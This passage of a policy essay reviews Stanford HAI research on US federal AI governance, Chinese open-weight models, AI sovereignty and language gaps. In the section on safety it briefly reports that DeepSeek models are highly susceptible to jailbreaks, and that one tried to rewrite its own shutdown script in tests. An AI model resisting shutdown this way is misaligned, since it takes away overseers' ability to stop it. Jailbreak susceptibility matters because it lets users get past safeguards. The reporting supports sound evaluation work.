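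The memo required chief AI officers at major agencies to be senior executives or the equivalent, and those at other agencies to be at least GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. Of the 80 officers, 71 already had another job, most often as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had hired from outside government, choosing a computer science professor. Just over half of the officers had identifiable technology experience outside government, and fewer had worked specifically on AI.

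Some of the officers interviewed defended the double roles, saying that an insider knows the agency's systems and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated position because they also had to answer questions from Congress, auditors and the press. Wang and colleagues suggested that agencies might move toward dedicated officers as their use of AI grows, which seems a sensible compromise.

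Funding was scarce at almost every agency. Only 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their 2025 budget requests. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, while other agencies asked for an average of $270,000 to run the equivalent office. Twenty agencies requested staff for the role, and none outside Defense asked for more than nine people. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Agencies may have included some AI spending in their general technology budgets, but these are still small offices for overseeing AI across a whole agency.

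The compliance plans gave little detail on practical controls. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 25 had written internal guidance on generative AI, 14 had specified safeguards, and only 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

All of this research measures whether agencies disclosed and completed what they had to do, but it cannot establish whether doing so helped. A capable chief AI officer with a real budget counts the same as an overworked official with an extra title, and a careful safety report counts the same as a useless one. Wang and colleagues say they could not assess effectiveness. They also warn of "compliance theater", in which agencies follow rules for show, and blame it on short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk paperwork. Public trackers could make this worse because they reward agencies for producing documents. The trackers are still useful as a first check,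 since agencies must adopt a safeguard before it can protect anyone.

Daniel Ho, who had co-written the white paper and both tracker articles, published *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration* with two other researchers in November 2026. The brief covers how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.

### Revocation and the duties that survived

HAI published the white paper on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump revoked Biden's order, and HAI stopped updating the tracker. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. But on 23 January Trump signed a new order that started a review of those actions.

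OMB issued two replacement memos on 3 April 2025. The White House (2025) presented them as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but they kept most of the structure that Wang and colleagues had studied. The memo on agencies' use of AI, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces, again gave agencies 60 days to name or retain a chief AI officer. It explicitly allowed them to choose an existing official with significant AI expertise, and it lowered the officer's minimum rank by one grade outside the major agencies. Agencies still had to publish compliance plans and list their uses of AI, and the major ones also had to publish strategies for adopting it.

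OMB merged two Biden-era categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into one called "high-impact AI". Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention. They must stop using any system that cannot meet these conditions. Brookings notes that OMB dropped some uses from its list of examples, including AI in election infrastructure, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. However, agencies must now disclose when they exempt a system from the rules. The second memo, on procurement, bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

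These memos apply only to the government's own AI. They did not restore the reporting duties that Biden's order had placed on companies developing the most powerful models.

Agencies have complied unevenly since then. Their new plans were due by 30 September 2025, and the trade publication FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. After the deadline for high-impact AI passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that the Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those that had met the requirements. Others were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

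Some agencies had reclassified their systems, so the stricter rules no longer applied. This may be a legitimate correction or a way around the rules, and outsiders need to see the agencies' reasons to know which.

### Advice to the White House and federal agencies

Meinhardt has also helped write Stanford's advice to federal agencies. In March 2024 she and ten co-authors urged the US Agency for International Development to make local perspectives the basis of its guidance on AI in international development. That December she and five co-authors recommended a stronger role for academia in public-sector AI in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a brief on the gap between universities and companies in frontier AI research. Stanford stands to gain from such a policy, but few universities can afford the computing power that large companies have.

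Her most wide-ranging advice came in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing an AI Action Plan. Meinhardt and six colleagues proposed four priorities for the government: treating open innovation as a competitive advantage, supporting scientific research, basing AI policy on evidence while protecting Americans, and giving government leaders the means to act. Two months earlier, the white paper on chief AI officers had provided a good argument for the fourth priority.

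In May 2025, Brookings suggested that the plan might continue the direction of the OMB memos. But in *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (July 2025), Meinhardt and four co-authors wrote that the finished plan favoured market-driven growth and light governance, a departure from Biden's approach. Both readings are reasonable, since the memos concern how agencies use AI and the plan also covers the industry that makes it.

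Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, later summarized the plan for Congress. His three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The Stanford group's four priorities did not include energy or exports, and Kratsios's list had no equivalent of their call for evidence-based protections. They agreed more on openness. Kratsios has promoted open-weight models to foreign governments, and Meinhardt went on to study China's open-weight models. Kratsios's list leaves out much of a long plan, so it is better evidence of what the White House wanted to stress than of everything it intended to do.

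Her recent advice has been about health. She co-wrote an account of a closed-door workshop on governing medical AI in July 2024, and in December 2025 she and five co-authors answered a request from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for comments on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices. They focused on chatbots that people use as therapists and recommended ways to reduce the harm these chatbots can do. In October 2026 she was one of 16 signatories of a second response, on how the FDA should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Jared Moore and Nicole Martinez-Martin also signed both responses.

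## Her evidence on Chinese open-weight models and the market for AI sovereignty

Meinhardt returned to Chinese technology in December 2025 with data on how widely it was used abroad. In January of that year, the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step, and the chipmaker Nvidia had suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct the impression that DeepSeek was China's only serious developer. Her co-authors were Sabina Nong, DigiChina editor Graham Webster, and two Stanford computer scientists.

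### What downloads measure

Nobody can count every use of an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Meinhardt and her co-authors relied mostly on data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of its downloads and US developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Developers also use the site to share derivatives, which are models they have adapted from existing ones, for instance by training Qwen further on legal documents. Of the new derivatives in September 2025, 63 percent were based on Chinese models.

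The lead in downloads was small, and downloads are a loose measure of use. An automated testing system might download a model a thousand times, while a company might download it once and use it to serve millions of customers. Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, since a developer who adapts a model has at least chosen to work with it, but a hobbyist's abandoned experiment counts as much as a model that a bank uses every day. Meinhardt and colleagues called these data "relatively basic" and asked for more research on real deployments.

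### How good and how open the models were

More than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open-weight models. They included large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, startups such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and non-profit laboratories. A policy aimed only at DeepSeek would therefore not cover most of them.

The models also scored close to the frontier. On 4 December 2025, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between competing answers, ranked 22 releases from five Chinese developers above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The top Chinese models tied for first place with the best closed American ones.

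This ranking makes the Chinese lead among open models look larger than it was. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 was 74 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Under the standard formula for such scores, that means voters would prefer GLM-4.6 about 60 percent of the time. The brief also gives scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scored 59, and only three of the 22 Chinese releases scored higher.

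Meinhardt and her co-authors warned that developers can game leaderboards and often report their own benchmark results, and that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. They cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, which had found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests. They still thought benchmarks were useful for comparison, especially indices that combine many of them.

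A high rank did not guarantee popularity either. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking tied for first place among open models on Chatbot Arena. But it had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI.

The 2025 ranking is now out of date. By August 2026 the leading Chinese open models included DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). That estimate is probably a better guide to the gap than the tie on Chatbot Arena, since people voting on short answers may not notice differences that show up in harder tasks.

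Chinese developers also worked hard on efficiency. Many used a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into parts and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. This design makes models cheaper to train and run, which is especially valuable to companies that US export controls have cut off from the best chips.

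Licences had become looser too. In December 2024 DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot kept only the condition that very large commercial users of Kimi K2 credit the model. Meinhardt and her co-authors thought that these licences and low running costs explained much of the models' appeal, because many users only need a model that is good enough.

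### Censorship, safety and where a model runs

The risks of using a Chinese model depend heavily on who runs it. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers keeps control of its data. If its employees use DeepSeek's app instead, DeepSeek holds the data and may store it in China, where the government could obtain it. Meinhardt and her co-authors noted that running the model through a trusted cloud provider also greatly reduces this risk. They knew of no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems.

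A model run locally keeps the behavior it learned in training, including censorship. Developers must follow China's content rules to offer a model there, and the effects can reach users abroad. According to the brief, the censorship is fairly easy to remove and does not deter many businesses. It also varies by language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so people who use it only in those three languages might not notice the censorship.

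Meinhardt and her co-authors cited CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking than comparable American ones. Jailbreaking is the use of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. CAISI also judged that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The brief also cites independent researchers who easily bypassed DeepSeek's safeguards, which matters because CAISI, as an agency of a rival government, is not a neutral judge.

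A local copy of a model is better for privacy but can be worse for safety, because the provider's filters do not come with the weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without those filters and in 12 percent with them.

### Why Chinese developers release their weights

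Meinhardt and her co-authors gave several reasons why Chinese developers release open-weight models. Researchers wanted credibility abroad and believed outside developers would speed up progress. Companies hoped free models would bring in customers for paid services. Alibaba can sell cloud computing to organisations that adopt Qwen, such as Singapore's national AI programme. DeepSeek has no cloud business but has reportedly installed its models for Chinese public bodies, and at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of them by March 2025. Competition also played a part. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had long praised closed models. Meinhardt and her co-authors were unsure how profitable any of this would be.

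They described the state's role as substantial but mostly indirect. Beijing had promoted open-source AI since 2017 and presented it to poorer countries as an alternative to American restrictions. It had also educated engineers and paid for research and computing infrastructure. But DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, which makes it hard to argue that Beijing planned the whole movement.

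Webster later put more weight on the scarcity of chips. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, and releasing the weights lets others serve them. Webster (2026) added in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that cheap open models undercut expensive American ones, which may please Chinese leaders who resent US chip controls. A more suspicious explanation is that China wants foreigners to depend on its technology. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China had spent almost two years "getting the world hooked" on its models.

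Scarcity explains DeepSeek's approach better than Alibaba's, since Alibaba has its own cloud and gains more from selling computing. Beijing may well welcome the resulting dependence, but Baidu's late change of course looks more like a response to competitors than part of a plan. The brief's mixed explanation best fits these differences between companies.

### Openness with conditions

In December 2025 Meinhardt and her co-authors saw "no imminent signs of a policy shift" but warned that a serious incident or security threat could quickly change Beijing's position. By July 2026 officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping called for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability".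 Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. But he thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to one.

China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) exempts technology that is already public. It also requires companies to register certain exports, including licences for foreign use, until the final rules take effect. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that new open-source releases would get automatic licences almost immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open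 release and overseas licensing within a week.

The spokesperson said that companies could offer even restricted models abroad through apps and programming interfaces without export approval, but that installing them on foreign servers would count as a technology export. Beijing therefore proposes to control installation on foreign servers, which gives foreign users the most independence, but not access through apps and interfaces, which can send their data to China. For now, the automatic licences make this problem mostly theoretical.

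DeepSeek added its own conditions on 3 December 2026. It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, it can follow the standard release procedure. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test it without external safeguards and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin before releasing the weights. The company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the policy is.

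Both Beijing and DeepSeek therefore still favour open release, but neither assumes that the most capable models will be released openly. The 2025 brief described roughly this risk, although it warned of a sudden restriction and Beijing's change has been more gradual.

### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Many governments have responded to their dependence on American and Chinese suppliers by seeking "AI sovereignty", or control over the AI their countries rely on. Meinhardt and three co-authors wrote in Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) that people use the term for incompatible things. The "harder" definition requires everything in a country's AI systems to be domestic, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The "softer" one allows a government to buy abroad as long as it keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage. Companies often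 mean something else, such as running AI on their own premises.

Suppose a ministry adapts Qwen to its national language and runs it on Nvidia chips in a local data centre. The ministry controls its data and can keep using the model even if Alibaba stops releasing new ones. This might satisfy the softer definition, but it fails the harder one because both the model and the chips are foreign.

Meinhardt and her co-authors blamed some of the confusion on older, unresolved debates about internet and data sovereignty. Governments also have conflicting goals. For example, a rule that data must stay in the country gives regulators more authority but can hinder international research. The authors advised governments to specify why they want to reduce a dependency and in which part of the technology.

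### What the vendors sell

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, examined what companies were selling as AI sovereignty. They searched public information on the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and counted only projects that met set criteria. For example, an Nvidia project had to be labelled an "AI factory", so an ordinary data centre with Nvidia chips did not qualify. By June 2026 they had found 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments and Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries. They also looked at some smaller companies, which they selected less systematically.

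The main products give buyers different kinds of control:

| Product | What the buyer gains | What remains dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI factory | A ready-made AI data centre, often run by a national telecoms company | Chips and software; switching to a rival means rewriting code |
| American-run cloud with added controls | Local data processing and, in some cases, its own encryption keys | The US company runs the service and must obey US law |
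| Cloud run by a local partner | Local management and more protection from foreign demands for data | The underlying Google or Microsoft technology |
| Disconnected cloud | A service that can continue if outside links fail | The vendor's technology, with some doubt about remote shutdown |
| OpenAI for Countries | Localised ChatGPT tools and sometimes local computing capacity | Closed models that the buyer cannot inspect or modify |

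Some of these gains are substantial. Local developers have obtained computing power they could not get before, and many governments can now keep sensitive records at home. But Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. The authors took this as an admission that a cloud with added controls is still subject to American law.

Smaller vendors also depend on foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI uses Nvidia chips, and others rely on foreign chip factories, clouds or models. According to the brief, companies building local-language models mostly adapted American open-weight ones. In the Hugging Face data, by contrast, most new derivatives had Chinese bases. Both could be true, since firms that sell to governments are a small and unusual group of developers, but the difference is another reason not to treat derivative counts as a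 measure of commercial or public use.

The survey is also limited by its reliance mainly on official announcements, which are better evidence of what vendors promise than of what customers are running. It discussed no Chinese vendors, even though *Beyond DeepSeek* had described Huawei selling DeepSeek through its cloud in Africa. A Chinese supplier may be a real alternative to an American one for an African government, though it brings dependence on China.

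### Interdependence or self-sufficiency

Meinhardt and her co-authors concluded that governments should focus on "calibrating interdependence". This means building critical capacity at home, buying the rest abroad and trying to keep the option of switching suppliers. Open-weight models help because a buyer can run and adapt them without the developer, although the buyer will probably still need foreign chips. Meinhardt had recommended a similar mix of diversification and selective domestic production for European supply chains in 2020. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, likewise recommend "strategic partial sovereignty".

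The best argument for self-sufficiency is that a country cannot rely on anything a foreigner can withdraw. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI chose to shelve its Stargate data centre project in Britain. Under Beijing's proposed controls, future open-weight models could also become harder to get. A country without alternatives has little bargaining power, and it cannot build a chip industry after a supplier has cut it off. Meinhardt and her co-authors made part of this argument when they wrote that softer sovereignty may create "a false sense of security".

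But very few countries could follow this advice. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) points out that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have sovereignty if it means being able to build, own and reproduce the technology. The July brief calls full self-sufficiency "a practically impossible feat", though it does not estimate the cost. Trying to achieve it could also leave a country with worse AI than its neighbours for years.

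The case for self-sufficiency is persuasive for services that a state cannot do without, such as military systems, but much weaker for everything else. Meinhardt and her co-authors would probably agree, since they support domestic capacity "where critical", but they do not offer a test for deciding what is critical. Their approach also has drawbacks. Malaysia has kept its options open by hosting both Amazon and Alibaba data centres, but Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, notes that this exposes infrastructure on its soil to both American and Chinese law.

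Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and James Landay, one of the authors, consults for Google. HAI says funders have no control over its research. The advice to accept some dependence on American companies suits these funders, but the authors also criticise the funders' products for locking customers in.

### Language gaps and world models

Countries also want their own models because existing ones often serve their languages badly. In Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), Meinhardt and eight co-authors explained that languages such as Swahili and Burmese have too little digital text, and that much of it is of poor quality or unrepresentative. Developers can train one model on more than 100 languages, a regional model on 10 to 20, or a model for a single language. Machine translation can produce more training text cheaply, but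 it may miss precise meanings and cultural context. The paper recommended subsidised computing, research in which speakers help create and even co-own the resources, and fair rules on who owns the data. Text is still scarce for most languages. According to *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adapting models to such languages, fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough digital text to influence model training. Meinhardt also co-wrote a February 2026 white paper on using AI to digitise neglected languages.

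In July 2026 she and eight others published a brief on world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change in response to an action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators must check whether a simulated environment is accurate enough for its purpose. If a model underestimates how easily cars skid in rain, a self-driving car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass a safety test in the same simulation. Zhang, Wald and colleagues found no existing benchmark adequate for safety-critical uses. They recommended wider access to data and computing power, stricter safeguards as a system gets closer to real-world action, and more public expertise in testing. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, runs World Labs, which develops world models, so the brief's call for independent evaluation would apply to her company.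 The brief also uses categories that she had published on the company's blog.
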